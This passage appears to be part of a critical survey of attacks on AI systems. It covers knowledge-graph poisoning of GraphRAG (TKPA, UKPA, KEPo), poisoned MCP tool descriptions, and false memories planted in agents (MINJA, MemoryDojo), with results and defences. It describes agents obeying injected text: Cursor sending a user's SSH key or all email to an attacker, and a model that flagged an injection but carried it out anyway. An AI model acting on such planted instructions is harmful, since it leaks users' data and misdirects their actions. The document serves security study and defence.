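$D$ is the number of relations the entity has inside the community. $C$ is its betweenness centrality, which measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two other entities. $T$ is the length of the community's summary. The score is based on the idea that an edit does the most damage where the entity is well connected and the summary is short. But length has little effect on the score. A summary of 4,000 words instead of 400 lowers it by only 28%, while an entity with 13 relations scores twice as high as one with 6.

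In the best-scoring community, the attacker keeps only the target entity, its immediate neighbours and their source passages. She ranks these passages by how central their entities are, how closely they match the question, and how strongly their tone could slant an answer. A language model then rewrites the top few, changing facts or tone but keeping the style. When the operator next builds the graph, the altered version goes into the community's summary.

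The team tested this on Microsoft's GraphRAG with three texts, *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia pages, and had a language model judge whether each answer had changed as intended:

| Text | TKPA success | PoisonedRAG success | Words changed, average | Words changed, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1% | 71.5% | 155 | 48 |
| Financial crisis of 2007–2008 | 89.5% | 68.9% | 325 | 76 |
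| Japanese asset price bubble | 91.2% | 70.8% | 334 | 113 |

The 93% in the paper's abstract is the highest of these results, and the average is 91%. Each text has only 20 to 30 questions, so a single question changes the result by three to five percentage points.

The claim that TKPA changes less than 0.06% of the text is also based on the most favourable case. The averages range from 0.16% to 0.81%, and even those may be too low. The team reports 94,496 words in *The Little Prince*, which is far too many for such a short book and looks more like a character count. If so, the share of words changed was several times larger.

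Rewriting one passage gave a success rate of 56%, two gave 81% and three gave 91%. Ranking passages by the graph's structure alone worked only 65% of the time, so tone and the match with the question matter too.

Each graph came from a single text, which helps the attacker. A company's collection would often include another passage that contradicts a fact she has rewritten, but a single text may not.

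It is also unclear how much TKPA's attacker needs to know. The paper assumes she has no access to the finished graph, but she can't calculate the vulnerability score without the graph's relations and summaries. *KEPo* leaves TKPA out of its comparisons on the grounds that the attack requires full knowledge of the database. The attacker could run GraphRAG on the public text, but her graph might differ from the operator's, especially if the operator has indexed other documents.

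### UKPA and broken references

UKPA doesn't need the graph. For each passage, a language model lists the pronouns and other phrases that refer back to an entity. It then writes several versions that weaken those references while staying grammatical and changing very little. The attacker extracts entities and relations from the original and from each version, and scores the difference:

$$I=\alpha S_{\text{entity}}+\beta S_{\text{relation}}+\gamma(1-S_{\text{vec}})$$

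$S_{\text{entity}}$ and $S_{\text{relation}}$ measure how many entities and relations appear in only one of the two extractions. $S_{\text{vec}}$ is the cosine similarity between the two passages' embeddings. The weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The version with the highest score replaces the original.

The last term seems to have the wrong sign. The paper describes it as keeping the new passage close in meaning to the old one, but $1-S_{\text{vec}}$ grows as the meanings diverge, so the printed formula rewards changes in meaning. The limit on the size of each edit partly offsets this. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which version of the formula produced the results.

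The team changed 32 words in *The Little Prince* and 60 in Wikipedia's page on the Russo-Ukrainian War, which is less than 0.05% of each text by the same doubtful word count. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Swapping words for synonyms without regard to references lowered accuracy only to 85% on both systems. All the accuracy figures are multiples of five, which suggests a test of 20 questions. If so, GraphRAG would have gone from 19 correct answers to 10.

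An operator who monitored only the graph's size would probably miss the attack. On the war page, Microsoft's GraphRAG extracted 347 entities and 379 relations before the edits, and 327 entities and 390 relations after them. But only 56% of the original entities and 28% of the original relations remained.

Some of that turnover may not come from the edits, because a language model can extract different relations each time it indexes the same text. The team does not report building a second graph from the unaltered page, which would have shown how much turnover occurs without any edits. The loss of accuracy is better evidence because it can be compared with the synonym test.

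### KEPo and an invented history

KEPo, short for Knowledge Evolution Poison, adds new text without changing the existing text. The attacker needs to publish somewhere the system will index and to ask the system questions, but she can't see its graph or model.

The attacker first asks the target question and notes the genuine answer. A language model picks out the fact in that answer and its date, then invents a later event that makes the attacker's answer true. It also invents an earlier state of affairs and writes the steps that connect all three. For example, if an online shop has had a 30-day returns period since 2023, the planted page might describe a 60-day period before 2023, the 30-day period that followed, and a cut to 14 days this month.

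Because the 30-day period is real, the indexing model is likely to attach the new relations to the same entities as the genuine policy. This puts them in the right community, which an isolated falsehood might never reach. The story also gives the answering model a reason to treat the false fact as current. GragPoison does this too, but KEPo builds the whole text around the story.

*KEPo* explains the advantage through conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text $Y$ is to a language model that has just read $X$:

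$$\text{C-PPL}(Y\mid X)=p(Y\mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to $Y$, and $|Y|$ is its length in tokens. A blunt contradiction of a known fact has a high perplexity, and a text that leads up to the contradiction with a gradual history has a lower one. Part of the reduction comes from averaging. If each token of a false claim has a probability of 1 in 100, the claim's perplexity is 100. Adding a history of equal length, with a probability of 1 in 4 per token, lowers the perplexity of the whole text to 20, even if the claim is as surprising as before.

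The ablation is more persuasive. KEPo succeeded 63% of the time on questions about stories with LightRAG's local search. The rate fell to 45% without the invented steps before the real fact, 47% without those after it, and 37% without either.

These are average success rates over three question sets, one on stories, one on medicine and the multi-step set MuSiQue. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the reply supported the attacker's answer:

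| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

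KEPo has no advantage on ordinary RAG, which supports the explanation that it does better on GraphRAG because its text fits into the graph. GraphRAG's global search is harder to attack because it ranks whole communities, and one planted text makes up little of a community. On MuSiQue, KEPo succeeded against global search only 10% of the time.

Some of these successes came on questions that the system would have got wrong anyway. Among questions it had answered correctly before the attack, KEPo's average success rate on GraphRAG's local search was 63%.

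A second version of KEPo links several planted texts through their best-connected entities to form one larger community, which raised the averages by less than two points. LogicPoison, an attack presented at the ACL conference in 2026, is designed to disrupt the logical connections in the graph instead of inventing a history for a fact.

### Permission to edit and permission to add

An attacker using TKPA or UKPA needs permission to edit a document that the operator will index. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, but other editors can undo the changes, and every revision stays on record. With UKPA, the attacker also has to spread edits through the whole text, and dozens of odd wording changes on one page might attract attention even if each looks harmless.

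A KEPo attacker only has to add text. She can put it on her own website, where nobody can revert it, but the operator must then choose to index that site. The genuine text also stays in the collection. A customer of the online shop could plant a KEPo text in a review, but couldn't use TKPA on the returns policy without access to the shop's files.

Checks on the source documents can't find changes made by an attacker with write access to the graph database itself.

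### Defences and their costs

The checks on wording caught few of the passages altered by TKPA and UKPA. A perplexity filter and a language model used to detect altered passages each caught between 4% and 12% of them. A check of how far each passage's meaning had shifted from the original caught 6% of UKPA's edits.

*KEPo* tested three other defences: rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scanning that text for suspicious patterns. None lowered the attack's success rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. The last two mainly target planted instructions, which KEPo's texts don't contain.

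Checking where a text came from can reduce accuracy, depending on how the operator does it. The source filter Yingyan He tested on building regulations caused no measurable loss of accuracy on the clean collection, but a variant that handled the graph's material differently lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points.

In *DMI-RAG*, a conference poster, Fei, Fei and colleagues instead train the answering model to cope with a damaged graph. They assume an attacker who can alter relations directly in the database. The model is trained to prefer answers based on the clean graph over answers based on a corrupted one, and to recognise when the pattern of connections has changed. A separate model produces harder corruptions as the answering model improves. Removing this escalation hurt the results more than removing any other part of the method.

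Corrupting 30% of the graph's relations lowered the trained DMI-RAG model's exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA from 46.2% to 39.8%, and the best competing method's from 43.1% to 30.2%. DMI-RAG was more accurate on the clean graph too, but training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, and answers took 38% longer.

The test corrupted nearly a third of the graph with an equal mix of added, deleted and relabelled relations. KEPo is a very different attack that adds a few well-connected relations with a plausible story. The test therefore shows that the model can tolerate a lot of damage, but not that it would reject one convincing false amendment.

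### Vandalism in knowledge panels and voice assistants

None of the graph-poisoning papers discussed here documents an attack on a deployed GraphRAG system, so the evidence level for TKPA, UKPA and KEPo is *laboratory test*. The nearest public cases involve Apple's voice assistant Siri and Google's knowledge panels, the boxes of facts in its search results.

On 12 August 2026, Google displayed a date of death for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was alive. McNeal (2026), in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, reported that a false claim of his death had appeared on Wikipedia that day. According to Dagens PS's *Google dödförklarade Sam Altman*, somebody made the edit at 09:47 UTC and editors corrected it 42 minutes later. Complex's *No, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Isn't Dead* reports that Google's error lasted a few hours, so it seems to have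 continued after Wikipedia was corrected.

tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* cites a Search Engine Watch reconstruction that traces the date of death to Google's Knowledge Graph, the structured database behind its search panels. Google acknowledged that vandalism of public sources can affect its results but didn't confirm that Wikipedia was the cause.

In an older case, somebody edited the graph itself. In July 2018, Siri wrongly announced that the comics writer Stan Lee had died, and Gizmodo traced the claim to a user who had added a date of death to Lee's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts that anyone can edit. The same year, a prank on Wikipedia led Google to list "Nazism" among the ideologies of the California Republican Party, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s reliance on Wikipedia makes it vulnerable to search pranks*.

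Copies of an edit can last much longer than a few hours. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer* describes a racist reply that Siri gave users over two months. The reply appeared to come from a stored copy of a June 2017 Wikipedia edit, and the link Siri offered led to a blank page. In November 2018, vandals put an obscene image on Donald Trump's Wikipedia page, and Siri displayed it. Apple stopped the prank by replacing Siri's direct answer with ordinary web results, as iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* reported.

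These cases show that a stranger's edit to a public source can reach a product that millions of people use. They only partly resemble GraphRAG poisoning because the products mostly copied a stored fact, image or piece of text. In the Stan Lee case, the vandal filled in the date field directly, so no language model had to extract a relation from prose. The false date also did not have to survive merging and summarising, or change the answers to other questions as a false relation in GraphRAG can.

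The vandals also made no effort to hide. A famous person's death is easy to check and thousands of people notice it, while a changed pronoun on a page about a financial crisis might stay for months. A GraphRAG operator who downloads Wikipedia once a month would also probably not copy an edit that lasts 42 minutes.

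## Poisoned tool descriptions

A tool's description enters the model's context in every session while the tool is connected, whatever the user asks, whereas a false relation in a knowledge graph affects an answer only when the question involves it. The tool's publisher writes the description, so an attacker who publishes a tool and persuades someone to connect it can put text into the model's context before the agent uses any tool.

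### How a description reaches the model

Under MCP, tools come from programs called servers. When an application connects to a server, it requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts. The application copies all of this into the model's context so that the model can choose a tool and fill in its arguments. When the model calls a tool, the application adds the result to the context too.

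The protocol sets no limit on a description's length or content. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) traced descriptions through the code of eleven agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and found that none checks the text. Many legitimate descriptions contain instructions, such as which date format a tool needs or which other tool must run first, so a malicious instruction can look much like a legitimate one.

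Suppose the online shop connects its support assistant, which already has tools for refunds and email, to an outside company's parcel-tracking tool. When a customer asks for a refund, the tracking tool's description is in the context with the others, even though there is no parcel to track. A sentence about refunds or email in that description could change what the model does.

### Invariant Labs' test on Cursor

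The security company Invariant Labs named the attack in April 2025. In the main experiment of its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), researchers connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to their own server. The server offered a tool that added two numbers, and the tool's description contained instructions for the model.

When the user asked for a sum, Cursor first read a configuration file that typically holds credentials for other servers, and the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. It passed both to the tool in an extra argument and explained the arithmetic to the user. Cursor asked for permission before calling the tool, but its dialog shortened the call and left out the part that contained the key.

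The second experiment used two servers. A trusted one provided a tool for sending email, and a malicious one again provided a tool for adding numbers. This time, the malicious tool's description contained a false rule about the email tool. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient, and the change appeared only in the arguments of the tool call. The attack did not require the user to use the addition tool.

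The evidence level for both experiments is *researchers' demonstration on a live product*. The experiments show that the attack could work on Cursor at the time, but Invariant Labs doesn't report how often it worked.

### Four forms of the attack

Attackers can use a description in four ways, and only some of them need the agent to call the poisoned tool:

| Form | What the attacker does | Does the agent have to call the poisoned tool? |
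|---|---|---|
| Hidden orders | Adds orders to the description of a useful-looking tool | Only if the tool itself collects the data or does the damage |
| Shadowing | Describes a false rule for using another tool | No |
| Change after approval, or "rug pull" | Replaces a harmless description once the user has accepted it | Depends on what the new description contains |
| Selection attack | Writes the description so that the model prefers this tool to its rivals | Yes, since the call is what the attacker wants |

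A rug pull only determines when the malicious description appears, so an attacker can combine it with any of the other attacks. Invariant Labs worries most about combining it with shadowing, because the user approves the tool while it is harmless, the agent never calls it, and the conversation log shows calls only to trusted tools.

Hidden orders and shadowing have the instruction status *injected instruction*, whether the text is there from the start or arrives in a rug pull. The model follows the publisher's text as an order, but the operator's own system prompt and instruction files don't change. The publisher still controls the text, and disconnecting the server removes it. These attacks could arguably be classed as *changed instructions*, because the application reloads the description in every session and may even place it inside the system prompt. A selection attack that only makes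 false claims about a tool's quality is *data only*.

### The MCPTox benchmark

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested hidden orders and shadowing on a larger scale. They took the tool lists from 45 real MCP servers, with 353 tools between them, and had language models write poisoned tools to go with them. Each test case paired one poisoned tool with a harmless user request. The paper reports 1,348 cases, although the counts for its three attack types add up to 1,497.

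For each case, Wang and colleagues put the poisoned description into the system prompt beside the server's real tools, submitted the request and recorded the model's tool calls. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the attacker's action. If the model called the poisoned tool instead, they counted the attack as a failure because a user might notice. Nearly a fifth of failures were of this kind, so the success rates exclude some runs in which the description did influence the model.

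Across 20 model settings, the attack success rate averaged 36.5% and was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. The most effective attacks altered an argument in a tool call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

Instructions that work in a tool's result don't necessarily work in its description. Wang and colleagues took instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of poisoned tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. The moved instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time on a model where MCPTox's cases succeeded 41.8% of the time. The researchers think a result gets more attention because it is the newest text in the context. A description is one of many, and the model has no reason to act on an instruction in it unless the text connects the instruction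 to the user's task.

They also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3, which can run with or without step-by-step reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at each of four sizes. Size had a less regular effect, as the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion version was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

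In these tests, the team recorded the model's intended tool calls but did not run them. The evidence level is therefore *laboratory test*, although the tool lists were real.

### Eighteen models in twelve configurations

Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software company Dynatrace, executed the tools in their tests. They combined 18 models with eleven frameworks and a plain connection to OpenAI's programming interface, and put each combination through 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs. In each run, the agent had access to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's address and logged anything that reached it.

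They counted a run as vulnerable ($V$) if a request reached that address or if the agent made a tool call on the attacker's behalf, and as resistant ($R$) otherwise. After excluding errors and combinations that the software didn't support, they had

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{V}{V+R}=\frac{2{,}113}{2{,}113+7{,}102}=22.9\%$$

This rate covers several routes into the model, including tool results. For the 26 scenarios that attack through an ordinary description, it was 27.2%.

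The secret verifiably reached the attacker's address in 255 runs, or 12.1% of the successes and 2.8% of all valid runs. The 2.8% figure probably underestimates theft, because in 1,067 other successful runs the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which logged the call and sent nothing on. A real attacker would already have anything included in such a call. The overall success rate of 22.9% overestimates theft, because 290 of the successes were only reads of a planted file.

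The model made far more difference than the framework:

| Model | ASR |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The newer Claude models did much better than the older ones, which counts against a general rule that capable models are easier to attack, though Mistral's newer model did worse than its older one. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 runs, citing the poisoned description, whereas refusals were rare in MCPTox a year earlier. However, in 4 of Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the order.

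A low ASR doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks. DeepSeek-R1 had an ASR of 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% here, but the two tests used different attacks and definitions of success. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure whether each model could do the user's task without an attack, and a model that rarely manages a tool call will rarely make a harmful one. The scenarios came from published work, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks.

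Nine of the twelve configurations had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for mechanical reasons. Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not allow two tools to have the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios before the model read anything. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call. The framework smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as code, which seems to make attacks easier.

The researchers' software may account for some of this similarity. In five frameworks, it kept the malicious tool when two tools had the same name, because the framework would otherwise have failed or dropped one of them. That removed an accidental obstacle like the one in Pydantic AI. The averages also hide large differences for individual models. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick, for example, varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar configurations. Still, *Weighing the Envelope* (2026)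 cites supporting evidence from *Safety Under Scaffolding*, in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in results.

### Winning the choice between tools

An agent often has several tools that could do a job, and it chooses between them mostly by reading their descriptions. According to *Weighing the Envelope*, in an attack called ToolHijacker, the attacker treats this choice as an optimisation problem and adjusts her tool's documentation until the model picks it. PoisonedRAG's attacker does roughly the same to get a passage retrieved, but ToolHijacker's attacker gets the agent to call her own program, which receives whatever data the agent passes to it.

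A poisoned description can also lead an agent to call an extra tool without replacing a competing one. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested this on tools that web pages offer to agents, using descriptions that presented an unnecessary tool as a standard step in the user's task. The agent called the extra tool and then continued the task, so the user still got the expected result and had less reason to suspect anything. A related test placed the instruction to call the tool in a description of more than 1,200 words, most of it filler about compliance.

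In those tests, the attack could still have some effect if the description appeared after the agent had received sensitive data but before it had finished the remaining steps. The effect dropped quickly as the task neared its end. Timing is less of an obstacle to attacks through an ordinary MCP tool, because its description is usually in the context from the start.

A tool description that praises the tool is advertising. It becomes an attack when it deceives, for example by falsely calling the tool a required step. The same distinction applies to pages written for AI search.

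### What vendors have found in public registries

In autumn 2026 the security company Ox Security published a study of 542,207 open-source components, compiled between July and October. The components included software packages from npm and PyPI, MCP servers, and agent skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious and 26% of the flagged skills.

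These figures come from the vendor, Ox Security, and are percentages of the items it flagged. The 22% is a share of flagged servers, not of all MCP servers. The magazine article doesn't include the number of servers or skills the company flagged, so readers can't convert the percentages into counts.

The comparison within the flagged group is more useful. Of the flagged servers, 16% contained code that runs on installation or import, a common method in ordinary malware. None of the flagged skills did, but 44% of them told agents to send data out. Attackers who publish skills seem to rely more on instructions than on code, which makes sense because a skill consists largely of instructions. A poisoned skill is also closer to *changed instructions* than a poisoned description is, since the user installs the skill's text for the agent to follow.

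Another security company, Snyk, reports at least one critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4% of those it scanned, which implies a total of about 4,000. This is also the vendor's own figure, and it covers malware and exposed passwords as well as prompt injection. It can't be used to fill in the number missing from Ox Security's study.

Publishing a malicious server is apparently easy. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that Ox Security found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 listed MCP servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that Ox also found that over 2% of the 5,095 host names it analysed no longer led anywhere, and that some were for sale. Anyone who bought one could impersonate the old server and send new descriptions to every agent still set to connect to it.

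These studies only weakly support *attempts by others observed in use* for poisoned descriptions. A flagged component may be a false alarm or a researcher's test, and neither study counts how many agents obeyed a planted instruction or how many users lost anything.

### Fake servers that needed no planted orders

Malicious MCP servers have probably cost people money, but through ordinary malware. In a campaign the security company Apiiro calls MIOU, attackers put servers on GitHub disguised as helpers for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported in December that the servers ran malware on Windows as soon as a coding agent started them. One part stole data, and another replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' own.

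In Apiiro's test, the MIOU malware ran before the agent's first tool call and didn't depend on the model reading or obeying anything. Neither an agent that ignored every planted instruction nor a prompt asking the user to approve a tool would have given any protection. None of the three grades of instruction status applies to MIOU, because it is malware in the form of an MCP server.

Apiiro counted about $49,900 sent to the attackers' addresses. It didn't publish a number of victims, and the total isn't a measure of their losses. The attackers reached users by manipulating GitHub's search, and one of their projects came first in 18 of the 54 searches Apiiro tried. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects, 1,222 appeared to be fake.

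An MCP server on the user's own computer runs with the user's permissions, so an attacker who gets one installed can steal files without manipulating a model. Poisoned descriptions are more useful to an attacker when the server runs elsewhere, because its code can't read the user's files or email but the agent may be able to. A scanner that looks for malicious code may also miss instructions written in English.

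### Whose job it is to check

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP development kit replied that the application should review tool calls. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control a server, and that Microsoft's documentation describes servers as trusted. deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, took a similar position but promised to clarify the documentation.

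Microsoft has a point, because connecting a server is a decision to trust somebody, like installing a program. But a user who trusts a company to track parcels hasn't agreed to let it decide where the assistant sends email. Shadowing extends that trust from one tool to all of them without warning the user.

### Pinning, scanning and permissions

Pinning directly counters rug pulls. The application stores a hash of each description when the user approves it and raises an alarm if the text later changes. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined did this. Pinning adds little overhead and works for remote servers too, although a remote server can still change its code's behavior without changing the description.

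Pinning can't help if the first version is already malicious, because it preserves the attack. Ox Security reports that 82%, apparently of the flagged servers, were malicious in the first version it observed.

MCP servers set to use the latest version fetch new packages every time the agent loads them, according to a Noma Security report described in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). Fixing the version number may not be enough to pin the code. In Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, the security company Corelight describes a server fixed to one release that ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks. When Corelight froze all the packages on five servers, the packages stayed the same through 457 starts. However, frozen packages also miss security updates until someone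 renews them.

A scanner checks a tool description for suspicious wording before the model reads it. Shaikh and Montaruli built one from the checks that experts commonly recommend, and it rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios. It missed attacks that placed the instruction outside the description or phrased it less directly. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), six of them because they legitimately referred the model to another tool on the same server.

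In *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, Alfred and Bob (2026) report much better results for Workloft's scanner, which combines such checks with pinning. It caught all 20 poisoned tools that they planted and flagged none of 42 real ones. These are the firm's own figures, from samples it chose, and with only 42 real tools tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 7%. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that an instruction in plain language could get past the scanner.

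A scanner that reads only tool descriptions also leaves tool results unchecked. Noma Security describes a case called ContextCrush, in which the attacker's instructions came from poisoned documentation that a coding agent had fetched to help a developer.

Permission limits instead restrict what the agent can do after it has read a malicious order. How well they work depends on what the user can see and how much one approval covers. In Invariant Labs' test, Cursor's dialog didn't show the user enough. Ox Security found that one approval covered too much in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which it tested with the old Haiku 3.5 model. A malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow such requests. The server then requested a file of passwords and got it without another prompt. According to Ox Security, Anthropic replied that the setting worked as the product's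 documentation described.

Asking the user to approve each tool separately doesn't stop shadowing, because the agent uses a tool that the user would reasonably approve. The programmer Simon Willison attributes the danger to the combination of private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. Invariant Labs recommends controls on what can pass from one server to another, and sells software that provides them. A narrower restriction might give the shop most of the protection it needs. If its email tool could write only to the address on the customer's order, a false rule in the parcel tracker's description could still confuse the assistant, but it couldn't redirect the email to the attacker.

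## MINJA and false memories planted through ordinary queries

AgentPoison's attacker needed a way to put false entries into an agent's memory. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (NeurIPS 2025), Dong, Xu and colleagues found that an ordinary user can get the agent to write them itself. In their attack, called MINJA, the attacker has no access to the memory store and only sends requests and reads the replies. The resulting records mislead the agent later, when another user makes a request.

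MINJA works on the same kind of agent as AgentPoison, one that uses its records of similar past requests as examples. Each record includes the reasoning behind the answer. The attack assumes that all users share one memory.

### How the agent writes a false record

Suppose a hospital's staff use an agent to look up patient data, and an attacker wants every request about patient A to return patient B's data. A doctor could then read the wrong prescription. The attacker needs a record in the agent's memory that pairs an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B. The agent wouldn't produce that reasoning on its own, because nothing connects the two patients.

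Dong and colleagues make the connection with bridging steps, which are general statements that A's data is now kept under B. These steps don't depend on the question, so the same ones work for prescriptions and blood tests. To get the agent to write them, the attacker adds an indication prompt to her question. This prompt is a short chain of statements leading to the same claim. If the agent accepts the claim, it begins its reasoning with the bridging steps, looks up B and saves the exchange.

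A doctor's question won't contain the added statements, so it may not match this first record closely enough to retrieve it. The attacker therefore uses progressive shortening. She asks again with the last statement removed. The agent retrieves its own earlier record as an example and copies the reasoning, although the new question gives it less reason to. She repeats this until only the ordinary question is left. If $a_v$ is the question about the victim, $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the added statements, $b$ is the bridging steps and $R_t$ is the reasoning about the wrong patient, the saved pairs change like this:

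$$\big([a_v,r_1,\dots,r_n],[b,R_t]\big)\to\big([a_v,r_1,\dots,r_{n-1}],[b,R_t]\big)\to\cdots\to\big(a_v,[b,R_t]\big)$$

The question in the last pair looks normal. Some agents save an exchange only if the user is satisfied with the result, but this check gives little protection when the user is the attacker.

### Results on three agents

Dong and colleagues tested an agent for health records, one for online shopping and one for multiple-choice questions. They tested nine victim-target pairs in each setting, such as two patients or two products. For each pair, the attacker sent 10 or 15 attack questions, mixed at random with 30 or 50 harmless requests from other users.

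An attack succeeded if the agent produced the false reasoning for a new question about the victim. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the MINJA paper, which reported that over 95% of injections were stored and that the attack succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets. The latest version of the MINJA paper reports averages of 98.2% for storage and 76.8% for attack success, but success exceeds 70% in only three of its six settings.

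The averages ranged from 57%, for swapping patients in MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, to 99%, for the shopping agent running on GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated requests hardly changed, except on the multiple-choice questions, where it fell by 10 percentage points.

More harmless records sometimes weakened the attack. Success on MIMIC-III fell from 69% to 31% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in this collection are short and similar for every patient, so a genuine record about somebody else can outrank a planted one. Success stayed above 80% on the shopping agent and a second collection of hospital records.

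The assumption of shared memory is convincing for a hospital or company agent that learns from all its staff, but less so for consumer assistants. Dong and colleagues cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone" as a way to share memories, but they don't show one user's memories reaching another user. Where each account has its own memory, they suggest that the attacker could hijack an account, which requires much more than sending a few questions.

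### A memory already in use

None of the harmless requests in the MINJA experiments concerned the victim. In a working hospital, staff would probably have asked about the patient before. Sunil and colleagues tested this case in January 2026 on a health-record agent. They gave it six genuine records before the attack, two of them about the victim, and then tried 50 differently worded indication prompts. These are the shares of attempts that led the agent to use the wrong patient's data:

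| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The two genuine records about the victim could fill two of the three places. Raising the number of attack requests from two to four made no significant difference. In the last row, the agent could retrieve all six genuine records and all four planted ones, yet GPT-4o-mini made the mistake much less often than when it had only planted examples. Correct examples therefore seem to help even when the model also receives false ones.

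Sunil and colleagues call these conditions more realistic, but only some of them are. The attacker sent two to four requests, compared with 10 or 15 in the original, and the whole test used one pair of patients and one question. The agent compared requests by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, while the original experiments used embeddings. Sunil and colleagues expect that millions of genuine records would make the attack much harder. That is plausible for a patient whom staff often ask about, but a newly admitted patient might have no genuine records in the agent's memory.

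The paper's storage figures are hard to interpret. When genuine records were present, its "injection success rate" fell to 27% for GPT-4o-mini but stayed near 100% for Llama, apparently because the metric measures retrieval for one model and storage for the other.

### From saving to acting

The attacker's text causes a harmful action only if the memory system saves it, its meaning survives any summarising, and the agent retrieves it for a later task and acts on it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps in five open-source memory systems.

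Their attacker, who is not a user, plants an instruction in a document, message or other tool result that the agent reads in its first session, and has no further contact with the agent. The agent then works through more tasks, each in a new session, so the instruction can persist only through its memory. Depending on the test, the attacker wants the agent to send a particular email or message, recommend a certain hotel or transfer $10 to her account. Conversation and tool results are only two of the possible routes into memory. According to Yang and colleagues, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* by Dash and colleagues (2026) describes the routes and tests six classes of attack.

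These results come from 93 runs per memory system with the model GPT-5.6-Luna, before the researchers tuned the planted text:

| Memory system | Runs in which it saved the order in some form | Later tasks for which it retrieved the order | Tasks in which the agent obeyed, once it had the order | Tasks in which the agent obeyed, out of all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% |
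| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% |

Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph, saved the order in 98.4% of runs. It retrieved the order for 33.4% of later tasks, and the agent obeyed in 23.2% of those:

$$0.334\times0.232\approx0.078$$

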